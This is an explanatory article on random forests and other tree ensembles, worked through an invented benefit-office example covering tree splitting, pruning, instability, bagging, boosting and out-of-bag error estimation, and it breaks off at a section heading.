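# Random forests and other tree ensembles: less overfitting, less arbitrary splits, and the cost in explainability

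## Why a single decision tree is unreliable

A random forest is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by averaging the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of yes/no questions to sort a case into a group of past cases with similar answers, then bases its prediction on the outcomes in that group. Hospitals, police forces and welfare offices have used tree-based models on spreadsheet-style records, with one row per person and one column per variable.

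In 1984, the statistician Leo Breiman and three colleagues published CART (classification and regression trees), the standard method for growing single trees. Breiman introduced the random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, in 2001. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) describes better stability as the primary motivation for the random forest. A model is stable if small changes in the data barely alter it, and single trees are unstable. Averaging makes the model harder to explain, because a person can follow one tree from top to bottom but not five hundred. Whether a public authority should accept that loss of explainability depends first on how badly a single tree behaves, and in what ways.

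### Growing a tree

In this invented example, a municipal office has enough staff to check only some of the benefit claims it receives. Its staff have fully checked 20 past claims and found errors in 8. For each claim, the office knows the claimant's age and how many months ago the claimant last contacted it. The office wants to score every new claim by the estimated chance that it contains an error, and plans to check any claim that scores above 0.5.

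The algorithm starts with all 20 claims in one group and looks for the best split, which consists of a variable and a threshold. *Decision Trees*, from the user guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the default search as exhaustive, meaning that the algorithm tries every midpoint between neighbouring values of every variable. Twenty claimants of different ages give 19 possible thresholds for age. The algorithm keeps the split that best separates faulty claims from clean ones, divides the group in two, and repeats the search in each part.

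For yes/no outcomes, the best split is usually the one that most reduces the Gini impurity. In a group where a share p of the claims contain errors, the impurity is 2 × p × (1 − p). This is the chance that, of two random picks from the group (putting the first back before taking the second), one is faulty and the other clean. A group with only clean claims or only faulty ones has impurity 0, and a half-and-half group has the maximum of 0.5. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives the CART formula for the reduction as the impurity of the group before the split minus the average impurity of the two groups after it, with each group weighted by its number of cases.

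Of the office's 20 claims, 8 contain errors, so p is 0.4 and the impurity at the start is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Suppose the best threshold for age is 35.5 years, halfway between a claimant of 34 and the next oldest, who is 37. Ten claimants are younger than 35.5, and 6 of their claims contain errors, which gives an impurity of 0.48. The other ten are older, with 2 errors and an impurity of 0.32. The weighted average is 0.40, a decrease of 0.08.

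The best threshold for time since last contact is 9.5 months. Of the 8 claimants who have been silent for longer, 5 have errors in their claims (impurity 0.469). Of the other 12, 3 have errors (impurity 0.375). The weighted average impurity is (8/20) × 0.469 + (12/20) × 0.375 = 0.4125, a decrease of 0.0675. Splitting on age reduces impurity more, so age becomes the question at the root of the tree.

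It wins narrowly. If the office used either split as its only rule and checked every claim in the worse group, it would misjudge 6 of the 20 claims: 4 clean and 2 faulty with the age rule, or 3 of each with the contact rule. The two splits produce the same number of mistakes but differ in Gini impurity.

The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step and never revises it. Nobody has a fast general method for finding the best whole tree, so practical programs make the best local choice and, according to scikit-learn, cannot guarantee the best tree overall. This weakness is most visible when two variables matter only in combination. Suppose errors occurred only among young claimants who had been silent for a long time and older claimants who had been in touch recently, in equal numbers. Neither age nor contact alone would separate the errors from the other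 claims, but the two together would sort every claim correctly.

A decision tree needs a rule for when to stop splitting. *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART* (2026) lists the usual criteria: a maximum depth, a minimum number of cases in each end group, or a minimum improvement from each split. The end groups are called leaves, and every case in a leaf gets the same prediction. If the office stops after its single split on age, the tree has two leaves. Claimants aged 35 or younger score 0.60, because 6 of the 10 training claims in their leaf contained errors, and older claimants score 0.20.

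### Overfitting and pruning

The office could let the tree grow until every leaf is pure. With 20 claims, that takes only a few more questions, and the resulting tree reproduces all 20 outcomes perfectly. But some of its leaves contain only one claim. If that claim came from a 41-year-old who was last in touch six months ago and got a figure wrong, the tree will give the next claimant who resembles them a score of 1.0, or complete certainty, based on one person's mistake. This is called overfitting, where a tree fits accidents of the training data and predicts new cases less accurately as a result.

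A single tree can also overfit real data. In scikit-learn's *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning*, a tree grown without limits on a breast cancer data set correctly classifies 100% of its training cases but 88% of the test cases. The perfect training score is no evidence that the tree will classify new cases well, since a tree with enough leaves can reach it on almost any data, even random data.

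A strict stopping rule prevents some of this, but it is short-sighted. A rule that demands an immediate improvement would halt at the root in the example where age and contact matter only together, before it had asked either of the two questions that jointly give a perfect separation. The more common advice is therefore to grow a large tree first and then cut back the branches that do not earn their place. Cost-complexity pruning, the method from the 1984 work, puts a price α on every leaf. It picks the smaller version of the tree that minimises

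R + α × (number of leaves),

where R measures how badly the leaves fit the training data. In scikit-learn's version, R is the average impurity of the leaves, weighted by their size. The office's tree with its one split costs 0.40 + 2α. Without the split, a single leaf holds all 20 claims and the cost is 0.48 + α. The two are equal at α = 0.08, so the split survives any lower price and disappears at any higher one. In a larger tree the program works out this break-even price for every branch, removes the branch with the lowest, and repeats.

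The analyst must also use data to choose α, but not the training cases, because the largest tree always fits those at least as well as any pruned tree. Instead, the analyst tries a range of values and tests each pruned tree on cases that were not used to grow it. In the breast cancer example, accuracy on the test cases peaks at α = 0.015. The demonstration uses the same test cases to choose α and to report accuracy, which slightly inflates the reported accuracy. An office that wants an unbiased estimate needs another set of cases that it has not used to choose α.

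### Bias and variance

Pruning reduces one kind of error, variance, but increases another, bias. Bias is the difference between a method's average prediction over many possible training samples and the best possible prediction from the same variables. Variance is how much the prediction for the same case would change if the model were trained on another sample. The remaining error is noise, which no model can remove. For example, two claimants of the same age with the same contact record may still differ in whether they filled in the form correctly.

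A tree with no splits gives every claimant the score 0.40. Another sample of 20 claims would shift that score somewhat, but much less than it would shift the score of a leaf with one claim in it, so the variance is low. The bias is high because the tree ignores everything the office knows about the claimant. The fully grown tree has low bias but high variance, so its scores are close to the truth when averaged over many samples, but may be far off in any one tree.

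scikit-learn's *Single estimator versus bagging* puts numbers on this with a simulation in which the true curve is known. The program draws 50 training sets of 50 points each, grows a full tree on every one, and compares the trees' predictions at 1,000 test points. The average squared error is 0.0255. Squared bias accounts for 0.0003 of it, noise for 0.0098, and variance for 0.0152. About 60% of the error thus came from the luck of which 50 points the tree happened to get. Those are unpruned trees on a toy problem with one variable, so the proportions will not carry over to benefit claims, but the pattern of small bias and large variance is typical of deep trees.

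Pruned trees keep much of that variance. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1994) compared single classification trees with the combined vote of 50 trees, each grown on a random resample of the same data. Breiman chose the size of the single trees by ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a tenth of the data for testing. The vote still made fewer mistakes on all seven data sets. Two of those results deserve less weight, because Breiman had duplicated cases to balance the classes before dividing the data, so copies of the same patient could land in both the training and test sets. Voting changes little when the trees all agree, so the gain is a sign of how much well-pruned trees still differed from one resample to the next.

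### Instability

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the resulting predictors. For example, suppose a member of the office's staff reviews one of the 8 faulty claims used to build the tree and finds that it was correct. The claimant is 29 and was in touch two months ago, so the claim belongs to both the younger group and the recent-contact group. Now 7 of the 20 claims contain errors, and the impurity before any split falls to 0.455. With the same thresholds, the two splits compare as follows.

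| Invented figures | Split on age (35.5 years) | Split on contact (9.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with the original labels | 6 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 5 of 8 and 3 of 12 |
| Decrease in impurity | 0.080 | 0.0675 |
| Errors after one correction | 5 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 5 of 8 and 2 of 12 |
| Decrease in impurity | 0.045 | 0.101 |

The contact split now wins by more than two to one, so it becomes the root of the tree. If the tree stops after one split, a 30-year-old who spoke to the office last month drops from a score of 0.60 to 0.17 and is no longer checked. A 50-year-old who has been silent for a year rises from 0.20 to 0.63 and is now checked. Their scores changed only because the office corrected a record in somebody else's file.

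Two features of trees make this possible. First, each later question applies only to the cases that earlier questions routed to it, so a different root changes the data used to choose every split below it. Second, good splits tend to be nearly tied. Bertsimas and Digalakis trace instability to situations where many models have similar predictive power, so that a slight change in the data changes which one is chosen, and the new model may look nothing like the old one. The age rule and the contact rule are tied in this way, with 6 mistakes each.

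Trees with different roots can still make the same predictions. If the age-first tree went on to split both halves on contact at 9.5 months, and the contact-first tree split both of its halves on age at 35.5 years, the two would end in the same four leaves and give each person the same prediction. For this reason, Bertsimas and Digalakis's measure of the distance between trees compares the conditions that lead to each leaf, regardless of their order. In practice, the greedy search chooses a new variable and threshold in every branch, so there is no reason to expect the two trees to end in the same leaves.

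More training data only partly solves this problem. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a text written for physicists, trees grown on slightly different samples can have drastically different structures; their performance can also vary widely on small samples, but with enough training data they perform equally well. That may be enough for a physicist but not for a benefit office, because two trees with the same overall accuracy can still send inspectors to different people.

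The problem also returns each time the office retrains. Bertsimas and Digalakis describe a physician whose decision tool is first built on a small data set and changes notably when more patients' records arrive. They grow a collection of trees and select those that stay closest to one another as data accumulate. Across six medical case studies, this made the trees 38% more stable on their measure and reduced predictive power by 4.6% on average. They also report that trees built by exact optimisation are more stable than those built by greedy search, but still unstable. A random forest averages over the variation instead of selecting stable trees.

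### The jump at a threshold

The original tree has one split, at 35.5 years, so a claimant aged 35 scores 0.60 and a claimant aged 36 scores 0.20, even if their claims are otherwise identical. With the cut-off at 0.5, the office checks only the younger claimant, so turning 36 in the week before applying is enough to avoid a check.

The exact position of the threshold is largely arbitrary. The training data contain nobody aged 35 or 36, so any threshold between 34 and 37 would divide the 20 claims in the same way and give the same decrease in impurity. The program takes the midpoint by convention. A threshold of 34.5 or 36.5 would have given these two claimants the same score.

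Even a stable tree that doesn't overfit can have jumps in its predictions, since each leaf has one prediction and the prediction must change somewhere. A larger sample would locate the threshold more precisely but wouldn't make the jump smoother. Pruning removes some thresholds but leaves the jumps at the others as abrupt as before. The obvious fix, as *Boosted decision trees* points out, is a bigger and more complex tree, whose many leaves allow finer gradations. But each additional leaf rests on fewer training cases, which brings back overfitting.

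Sometimes a tree is right to predict a jump. If people over the pension age file a simpler form, the error rate drops at that age, and a tree will capture this better than a smooth curve. Laws also contain sharp lines, such as an income limit for a benefit, but a legislature chose that limit and can defend it or move it, whereas the split at 35.5 in the office's tree came from a gap between two people in a sample of 20.

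### A reason to read aloud

Despite these weaknesses, a single tree has one large advantage. The answers on the path from the root to the leaf fully explain each prediction, so the office needs no second model to explain it. The office can tell the 30-year-old, "We are checking your claim because you are 35 or younger, and in our records 6 of 10 claims from people of that age contained errors." Nothing else entered the score, so the claimant knows the whole reason and can object to it if they find it offensive or think it unlawful.

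Larger trees keep this property as long as the paths stay short. The 1984 work opened with heart attack patients for whom a hospital had recorded 19 variables in the first 24 hours. The American Mathematical Society's explainer *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* describes how the method reduced these to at most three questions, about the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in that period, age, and whether they had sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. By the same account, the resulting test for the risk of dying within 30 days was more accurate than any other known at the time. A nurse could apply it without a computer. Breiman later gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, grades that Bertsimas and Digalakis quote with approval.

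The A+ needs some qualification. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that a path often contains conditions that the outcome did not depend on. Suppose the office's tree first selects for a check every claimant who has been silent for more than 9.5 months, then selects any of the rest whose payslip is missing. A claimant with recent contact and no payslip would hear, "You were in touch recently, and your payslip is missing." The first half is true but irrelevant, because the office checks everyone with a missing payslip, whenever they were last in touch. Izza and colleagues found such irrelevant conditions in trees from several learning programs, in published textbook examples, and even in trees optimised to be as small as possible. They also prove that the irrelevant conditions can outnumber the relevant ones by an arbitrarily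 large factor. Their algorithms remove the irrelevant conditions in negligible time, so the office can trim a path before reading it out.

Instability does more damage to the explanation, and trimming the tree does not help. A 30-year-old who has not been in contact for a year faces a check under both versions of the office's tree, with scores of 0.60 and 0.63. The reason for the check is the claimant's age before the correction and the missing contact afterwards, when age plays no part. Each reason is a complete and accurate account of the tree in use at the time, but the claimant cannot learn from either tree which of the two really makes a claim risky.

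## Growing a random forest

The office could keep both of its trees, the one that starts with age and the one that starts with contact, and average their scores. The 30-year-old who spoke to the office last month scored 0.60 under the first tree and 0.17 under the second, so the average is about 0.38. A random forest does the same with hundreds of trees. The office has only one set of past claims to grow them from, so the program uses chance to make the trees differ.

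### The procedure

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, set out the standard recipe. Applied to the office's 20 claims, it has four steps.

1. Draw 20 claims at random from the 20, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some claims turn up two or three times and others not at all. Statisticians call the result a bootstrap sample.
2. Grow a tree on this resample. At every split, pick a few variables at random and search for the best split among those only. Continue until the leaves are pure, and do not prune.
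3. Repeat the first two steps with fresh random draws until there are, say, 500 trees.
4. Send each new claim down every tree and average the scores, or let the trees vote.

The chance that all 20 draws miss a particular claim is (19/20)^20, or about 0.36, and in large data sets it is about 0.37. Each tree is therefore trained without about seven of the 20 claims. The office can use these omitted claims to compute the out-of-bag error, which is the error when each claim is predicted using only the trees trained without it.

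The random choice of variables in step 2 matters most when one variable is much stronger than the rest. If the office recorded 30 variables and the program searched all of them, the strongest would probably come first in nearly every tree. When the program searches only five, chosen at random, at each split, the strongest variable is available at the root of about one tree in six, and the other trees start with a different one.

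Voting and averaging give the same result when every leaf is pure, because each tree's score is then 0 or 1 and the average is the share of votes. They can differ when leaves are larger. Three trees with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 average 0.57, above the office's cut-off of 0.5, but only one would vote for a check. In Breiman's 1996 experiments, the two methods had almost identical error rates. An office that needs a score to rank claims will want the average.

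### Bagging on real data

Without the random choice of variables, the procedure is called bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. Breiman used it to grow the 50 voting trees he compared with single pruned trees. In the version he published in 1996, he pruned the bagged trees too. On each of six real data sets, he set aside a random 10% of the cases for testing, repeated the comparison for 100 random splits, and averaged the error rates. A seventh data set, waveform, was simulated, with 300 training cases and 1,500 test cases each time. For some larger data sets, he used one fixed split into training and test cases.

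The table shows results for seven of these data sets, next to the error rates that Breiman reported in 2001 for forests with a random choice of variables.

| Errors on test cases (%) | One pruned tree | 50 bagged trees | Random forest of 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (simulated) | 29.1 | 19.3 | 17.2 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 11.2 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
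| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 20.6 |
| Letters | 12.6 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.6 |

Bagging beats the single tree on every data set in the table, and the forest beats bagging on all but the diabetes data. The last two columns come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The table leaves out the heart attack data, where duplicated patients make the drop in error from 4.9% to 2.8% hard to trust. With numerical outcomes, such as house prices, 25 bagged trees reduced the squared error by 21% to 46% on five data sets.

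The gains from bagging depend on how much error a better method could remove. No method can get below 14% error on the waveform data, so bagging removed about two-thirds of the avoidable error there. It removed very little on the diabetes data, where Breiman suspected that the trees were already close to the lowest achievable error, since the best of 22 methods in another comparison misclassified 22.3%.

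He also bagged a stable method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the outcome of the most similar past case. Bagging it with 100 resamples left the error rate unchanged, to the first decimal, on all six data sets he tried. Each past case is in about 63% of the resamples, so the original nearest neighbour's outcome nearly always wins the vote. Bagging improves trees because they change so much from one resample to the next.

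A vote can also make predictions worse. It removes the disagreement between trees, which helps only where most of them are right. In an example from Breiman, adapted here to the office's claims, suppose that 90% of claims of a certain type are clean and 60% of the trees call them clean. A single tree picked at random is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, whereas a large vote always gives "clean" and is right 90% of the time. If only 40% of the trees call the claims clean, the single tree is right 42% of the time and the vote 10%.

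### Why more trees stop helping

The gain from averaging follows from a short calculation. Take one claimant and let σ² be the variance of a single tree's score for that person, over new training samples and new random draws. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores that two trees in the same forest give that person. The sum of B scores has a variance made up of B terms of size σ², one for each tree, and B(B − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair of trees. Dividing the sum by B divides its variance by B²:

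variance of the average = [Bσ² + B(B − 1)ρσ²] / B² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

The second term shrinks as the forest grows. The first does not contain B at all.

Suppose bagged trees have σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6. Offering only a few variables at each split makes each tree a little worse but also makes the trees less alike, so suppose σ² rises to 1.1 and ρ falls to 0.3.

| Number of trees | Variance with ρ = 0.6, σ² = 1 | Variance with ρ = 0.3, σ² = 1.1 |
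|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.407 |
| 100 | 0.604 | 0.338 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.331 |
| No limit | 0.600 | 0.330 |

In an invented example, making the trees less alike lowers the variance by 0.266, even though each tree becomes less reliable, while going from 100 bagged trees to infinitely many lowers it by only 0.004. This difference illustrates why Breiman added the random choice of variables to bagging.

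Averaging does not reduce bias, because the average of many trees has the same expected prediction as a single tree. Step 2 therefore uses deep, unpruned trees, which have low bias.

In *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, O'Connell (2026) derives the same formula for forests of any size, treating the cases' variables as fixed and their outcomes as random. In a simulation with 400 cases and 10 variables, O'Connell drew 300 new sets of outcomes and grew forests on each. As the number of trees rose, the variance of the predictions levelled off within 1.3% of a floor that O'Connell estimated separately from forests of 8,000 trees.

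The variance has a floor because all the trees learn from the same cases. The office wrongly recorded the 29-year-old's claim as faulty, and that claim is in 64% of the resamples. It raises the scores of young claimants in many of the trees grown from those resamples, and it would appear just as often in the resamples for a thousand more trees. O'Connell proves that this reuse is enough to keep the variance above zero.

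O'Connell also argues that trees are correlated because they tend to find similar splits, and that this would be true even of trees grown on entirely separate people. That is doubtful, because O'Connell's formula for this part multiplies the weights that two trees give the same person's outcome and adds up the products, so the total is zero if the trees have nobody in common. Two such trees may agree because they have found the same pattern, but their random errors are independent. Similar splits do matter in an ordinary forest, because they repeatedly put the reused cases into the same leaves.

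More cases lower the floor. In O'Connell's simulations, it was consistently lower with 400 cases than with 200. If an office wants steadier scores than a large forest provides, it therefore needs more checked claims or trees that are less alike.

### Strength and correlation

Breiman proved in 2001 that the error rate of a forest on new cases settles down as trees are added. With probability 1 it converges to a limit, which for yes/no outcomes is

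P(fewer than half of all possible trees classify the case correctly).

"All possible trees" means all the trees that the random procedure could grow from the given training data. Breiman concluded that adding more trees does not make a forest overfit. But the theorem puts no upper bound on the error rate that the forest converges to, which includes any mistake that all the trees share.

A second result shows that the limit depends on the trees' strength, s, and their correlation, ρ̄. The margin for a case is the share of trees that classify it correctly minus the share that vote for the most popular wrong answer, and the forest is wrong when the margin is negative. The strength s is the average margin over all cases. With two classes, s is twice the average tree's accuracy minus 1, so s = 0.6 means that the average tree is right 80% of the time. The correlation ρ̄ measures how much two trees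 tend to be right and wrong on the same cases. It differs from the ρ in the variance formula, which compares two trees' scores for one person over many training samples.

To be negative, a case's margin has to lie at least s below the average. Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a quantity strays far from its mean, caps the probability of this at the variance of the margin divided by s². Breiman showed that this variance is at most ρ̄(1 − s²), which gives

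error rate of the forest ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s².

With s = 0.6 and ρ̄ = 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × 0.64/0.36, or about 36%. But the average tree in this forest is wrong only 20% of the time, so the bound allows the forest to be worse than its average tree. This makes the bound useless for predicting the forest's error. It is more helpful for designing a forest, because it falls when the trees get stronger or less correlated, and it shows how much the correlation must drop to make up for weaker trees.

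Breiman's simulation had ten classes and 1,000 variables, each of which was only a weak predictor of the class. Even the best possible method would have misclassified 1% of the cases.

| Variables offered per split | Error of the average tree | Strength | Correlation | Bound (rounded) | Error of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 2.5 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 3.0% |
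| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 0.8 | 2.8% |

A bound of 2.5 is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1, and a bound of 0.9 is thirty times the actual error. Still, the bounds rank the three forests correctly. Trees that were wrong on most cases combined into a forest that was wrong on only 3%, because they rarely made the same mistake. Later researchers have disputed whether low correlation between trees fully explains why forests work.

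### The number of trees

Adding trees takes more computing time but has few other drawbacks, so the usual advice is to grow as many as the office has computing time for. The number of trees needed for the error to level off varies a lot. On the waveform data, Breiman's bagged trees misclassified 21.8% of cases with 10 resamples, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with either 50 or 100. In the simulation with 1,000 weak variables, the forest that chose among 10 variables needed 2,000 trees for its error to level off.

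In *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026) give a rule for choosing the number of trees instead of guessing it. Their program grows a forest to three sizes, for example 100, 150 and 225 trees, and computes an out-of-bag score at each. If the score still changes by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.1%, between the two larger sizes, the program tries larger forests. If the score is flat across all three, it tries smaller ones. On most of their standard data sets, the rule gave fewer trees than analysts commonly use. Two data sets, with 10,000 and 100,000 variables, needed far more, and even 5,000 trees may be too few for them.

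The tolerance should not be smaller than the effect of one case. With 1,000 past claims and an accuracy of about 0.6, one more correct classification raises the accuracy by 1 part in 600, or 0.17%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the office would keep growing trees for an improvement of just one claim.

Adding trees usually does no harm, but it can raise the expected error rate if the data contain cases that most trees get wrong, as Probst and Boulesteix showed in an analysis cited by Porvatov and colleagues. If each tree has a 60% chance of misclassifying a particular claim, a vote of three trees gets it wrong 65% of the time and a vote of 101 trees about 98% of the time. The expected squared error of the averaged score never rises as trees are added, which is another reason to judge a forest by its scores as well as its yes/no answers.

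A flat error curve also doesn't guarantee that each person's score has stabilized. Two forests of the same size, grown on the same claims with different random draws, can be equally accurate and still give the same person different scores. The typical gap between those scores shrinks with the square root of the number of trees, so halving it takes four times as many trees.

### Variables per split

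The number of variables considered at each split most directly controls the trade-off between the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them. O'Connell shows that if the program picks q of p variables at random for a split, two trees share q²/p candidates on average at that point. With 60 variables, two trees share about one candidate if the program picks 8 for each, and 15 if it picks 30.

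Breiman varied the number of variables offered at each split from 1 to 50 on a set of sonar readings with 60 variables and 208 cases, growing 400,000 trees in all. Beyond about four variables, the trees stopped getting stronger but kept getting more alike. The error fell slightly until somewhere between four and eight variables, then rose slowly. On the larger satellite data set, strength kept rising and the error fell a little as he offered more variables.

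Common defaults for the number of variables to try at each split are the square root of the total number of variables, or a third of the total. Breiman used roughly the base-2 logarithm of the total plus one, which gives 6 for 60 variables, and found that the choice seldom mattered much. Across his data sets, the error with a single random variable differed from the error with the larger number by less than one percentage point on average. The default is probably too low for data with many variables of which few are informative, since most splits will then have nothing useful to choose from. It is probably also too low for data with many categorical variables, such as type of housing or nationality, for which Breiman needed two to three times his usual number.

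### Leaf size and resample size

Breiman grew classification trees until they could split no further, but for numerical outcomes he stopped at groups of fewer than five cases. A larger minimum leaf size makes each tree steadier and cruder. According to O'Connell, it also makes the trees more alike, so averaging them helps less. Larger leaves make most sense when outcomes are noisy.

The standard resample is as large as the original data but leaves out about 37% of the cases. A reader of Breiman's 1994 report suggested that leaving out so many cases wasted data. Breiman tried resamples of twice the size, which leave out only 14%, and found no improvement.

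Recent theory suggests going in the opposite direction, toward smaller samples. In *Exact Finite-Sample Variance Decomposition of Subagging*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) study trees that each get a random share α of the cases, drawn without putting any back. They divide a tree's variance into a part due to the effects of single training cases, a part due to pairs that matter only in combination, and so on. Averaging over all possible subsamples leaves at most α^c of the part that depends on c cases together. For the five-case part, at most about 10% remains with α = 0.63, but only 0.2% with α = 0.3. Deep trees have a lot of variance from such combinations, because whether a claim ends up in a given leaf depends on many other claims. Su and colleagues conclude that the usual 63% is often too high for deep trees.

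With smaller resamples, each tree learns from fewer cases and its bias grows. Smaller resamples are also risky when the outcome is rare. If 50 of 1,000 past claims contained errors, a 30% subsample would include only about 15 of them. The theory describes the effect of changing the resample size but doesn't give one best size for all data, so an office would have to compare a few sizes on its own data.

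The best value of one setting depends on the others, so it can help to tune them together. Porvatov and colleagues got clearly better scores on two credit data sets, with 30,000 and about 120,000 borrowers, when they tuned leaf size and variables per split along with tree depth instead of depth alone. On four other data sets, tuning all three mostly gave lower scores than tuning depth alone after the same number of trials.

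They also found that tuning everything at once beat a two-stage procedure, which tuned the other settings with 100 trees and then enlarged the forest to 2,565. Some of that advantage may not be real, because the joint search's score is the best of 120 noisy out-of-bag scores, while the two-stage procedure's score comes from one newly grown forest. None of these comparisons used separate test data.

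### Boosting

Boosting, the other main way to combine trees, grows them in sequence, training each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Several public authorities have used boosted trees instead of a random forest, and the two methods need different safeguards.

In gradient boosting, the most common version today, the office would start by giving all 20 claims the same score of 0.40, the overall share of errors. Subtracting this score from each outcome leaves a remainder of 0.60 for a faulty claim and −0.40 for a clean one. The next tree predicts these remainders. If it has a single split, the best one is again at age 35.5, and the average remainder is 0.20 for younger claimants and −0.20 for older ones. The program adds only a fraction of these averages to the scores, and this fraction is called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, younger claimants move to 0.42 and older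 ones to 0.38.

The program then computes new remainders and fits the next tree to those. The first tree has already accounted for part of the age difference, so if the long-silent claimants are as often young as old, contact at 9.5 months is now the better split. The second tree adds 0.0225 for the long-silent and subtracts 0.015 for everyone else. A young claimant with no recent contact now scores 0.4425, and an older one who was recently in touch scores 0.365. Hundreds more small steps follow. This version minimises squared error to keep the arithmetic simple. Programs usually use another measure of error for yes/no outcomes, but the sequence is the same.

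Each tree in a random forest predicts the original outcomes independently of the other trees, so adding trees makes the average more precise without making the model more complex. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, so adding trees does make the model more complex. At first this reduces bias, which is why boosting works well even with very small trees. Eventually, most of the remaining error is noise, and further trees fit that noise. The analyst therefore has to choose the number of boosted trees as carefully as the penalty α in pruning, by monitoring the error on held-out cases.

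How soon boosting starts to overfit depends on the method and the data. Breiman ran AdaBoost, an earlier form of boosting, for a very large number of rounds on several data sets and saw the test error level off. He also cited other researchers' experiments in which AdaBoost, using much simpler trees, may have overfitted after thousands of rounds.

After each tree, as the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes, AdaBoost increases the weight of the misclassified training cases and decreases the weight of the rest, so the hard cases count for more in growing the next tree. This becomes a problem when a case is hard only because somebody recorded the wrong outcome. Breiman changed 5% of the training labels at random in nine data sets and measured the relative increase in error rates. AdaBoost's error rose by 43% on the breast cancer data and by 49% on a data set of votes in the US Congress.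 The standard random forest's error rose by at most 8% on any of the nine.

Wrong labels are a realistic worry for a benefit office, because past checks will have missed some errors and recorded others that did not exist. The experiment's results do not carry over directly to today's gradient boosting programs, which use other measures of error and smaller steps. An office could easily repeat the experiment on its own records by flipping 5% of the training outcomes and comparing how much worse the forest and the boosted model become.

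Neither random forests nor boosting is more accurate on every data set. AdaBoost had a higher error than the forest on five of the seven data sets in the first table of this section and a lower error on the other two, ionosphere and letters. Porvatov and colleagues note that analysts generally consider boosting more powerful, but that a random forest came first in a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 data sets.

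## Checking that the forest has not overfitted

No method predicts best on every data set, so the office has to measure how well its own forest predicts, and it cannot do that with the forest's scores for the training claims. For example, in a forest of 500 unpruned trees, about 321 have the claim from the 41-year-old who got a figure wrong in their resample, and all of them give it a score of 1 because their leaves are pure. If only 36 of the other 179 trees do the same, the forest's score is 357/500, or 0.71, and the office would count the claim as correctly selected for a check. But the trees grown without the claim give it an average of 36/179, or 0.20, so the office would probably have missed it if it had arrived as a new claim.

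### The out-of-bag estimate

The claim's out-of-bag score is 0.20. The out-of-bag error is the share of the 20 claims whose out-of-bag scores fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

The chance that a tree's resample misses a particular claim is (1 − 1/n)^n, where n is the number of claims. For large n this is close to 1/e, or about 37%, because the logarithm of 1 − 1/n is close to −1/n, and multiplying that by n gives about −1. Each out-of-bag score therefore uses only about 37% of the trees. In a forest of 25 trees that is about nine, which makes the error estimate noisy and usually a little too high, but with 500 trees the effect is very small.

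*Out of (the) bag* notes that out-of-bag errors are popular because they need only one forest. Cross-validation needs a new forest for each portion of the data it sets aside. With leave-one-out cross-validation, the office would grow 20 forests, each leaving out a different claim. According to *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests* (2022), the out-of-bag error is almost equal to the leave-one-out error when the number of trees is very large.

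The out-of-bag error can be too high for yes/no outcomes. Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found the largest overestimates when the two classes were equally common and the data had few cases and many variables. As an extreme example, suppose 10 of 20 claims are faulty and no variable helps to predict which. Leaving out a faulty claim leaves 9 faulty and 10 clean ones, so the trees grown without it lean towards "clean", which is wrong. The reverse happens when a clean claim is left out, so the out-of-bag error rises above the 50% expected from guessing. Janitza and Hornung also found that the size of the overestimate depends on the number of variables offered per split, and they question whether analysts should use the out-of-bag error to choose that number.

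### Where the estimate misleads

More serious mistakes come from underestimating the forest's error. The out-of-bag error is a fair estimate only if the left-out claims are as unrelated to the training claims as future claims will be.

Several records of the same person break this condition, as the duplicated heart patients did in Breiman's experiment. If someone has three claims in the data, about 86% (1 − 0.37²) of the trees that missed one of them have at least one of the other two in their resample. The claims share a birth date, a household and perhaps an error from misreading the same question, so a deep tree can easily put them in the same leaf. Some of the resulting accuracy is real if the same people will claim again, but it doesn't show the office how well the forest predicts for first-time claimants. Resampling people instead of claims fixes this, because each tree then gets all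 of a person's records or none.

Information recorded after a claim would have been scored can do more damage. Suppose the office exports its records today, including the time since each claimant's last contact. Whenever staff found an error, they wrote to the claimant and the claimant replied. The faulty claims now show recent contact, so the forest learns that recent contact predicts errors, although the opposite was true when the claims came in. The out-of-bag error is misleadingly low because the left-out claims contain the same later information. To prevent this, the office must reconstruct every variable as it stood on the day the claim would have been scored.

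The out-of-bag error also cannot detect a change in the population, because every claim it uses comes from the same past period. If a new form removes a confusing question, or a recession brings in claimants with irregular earnings, the old relationship between age, contact and errors may no longer hold.

### The checks in order

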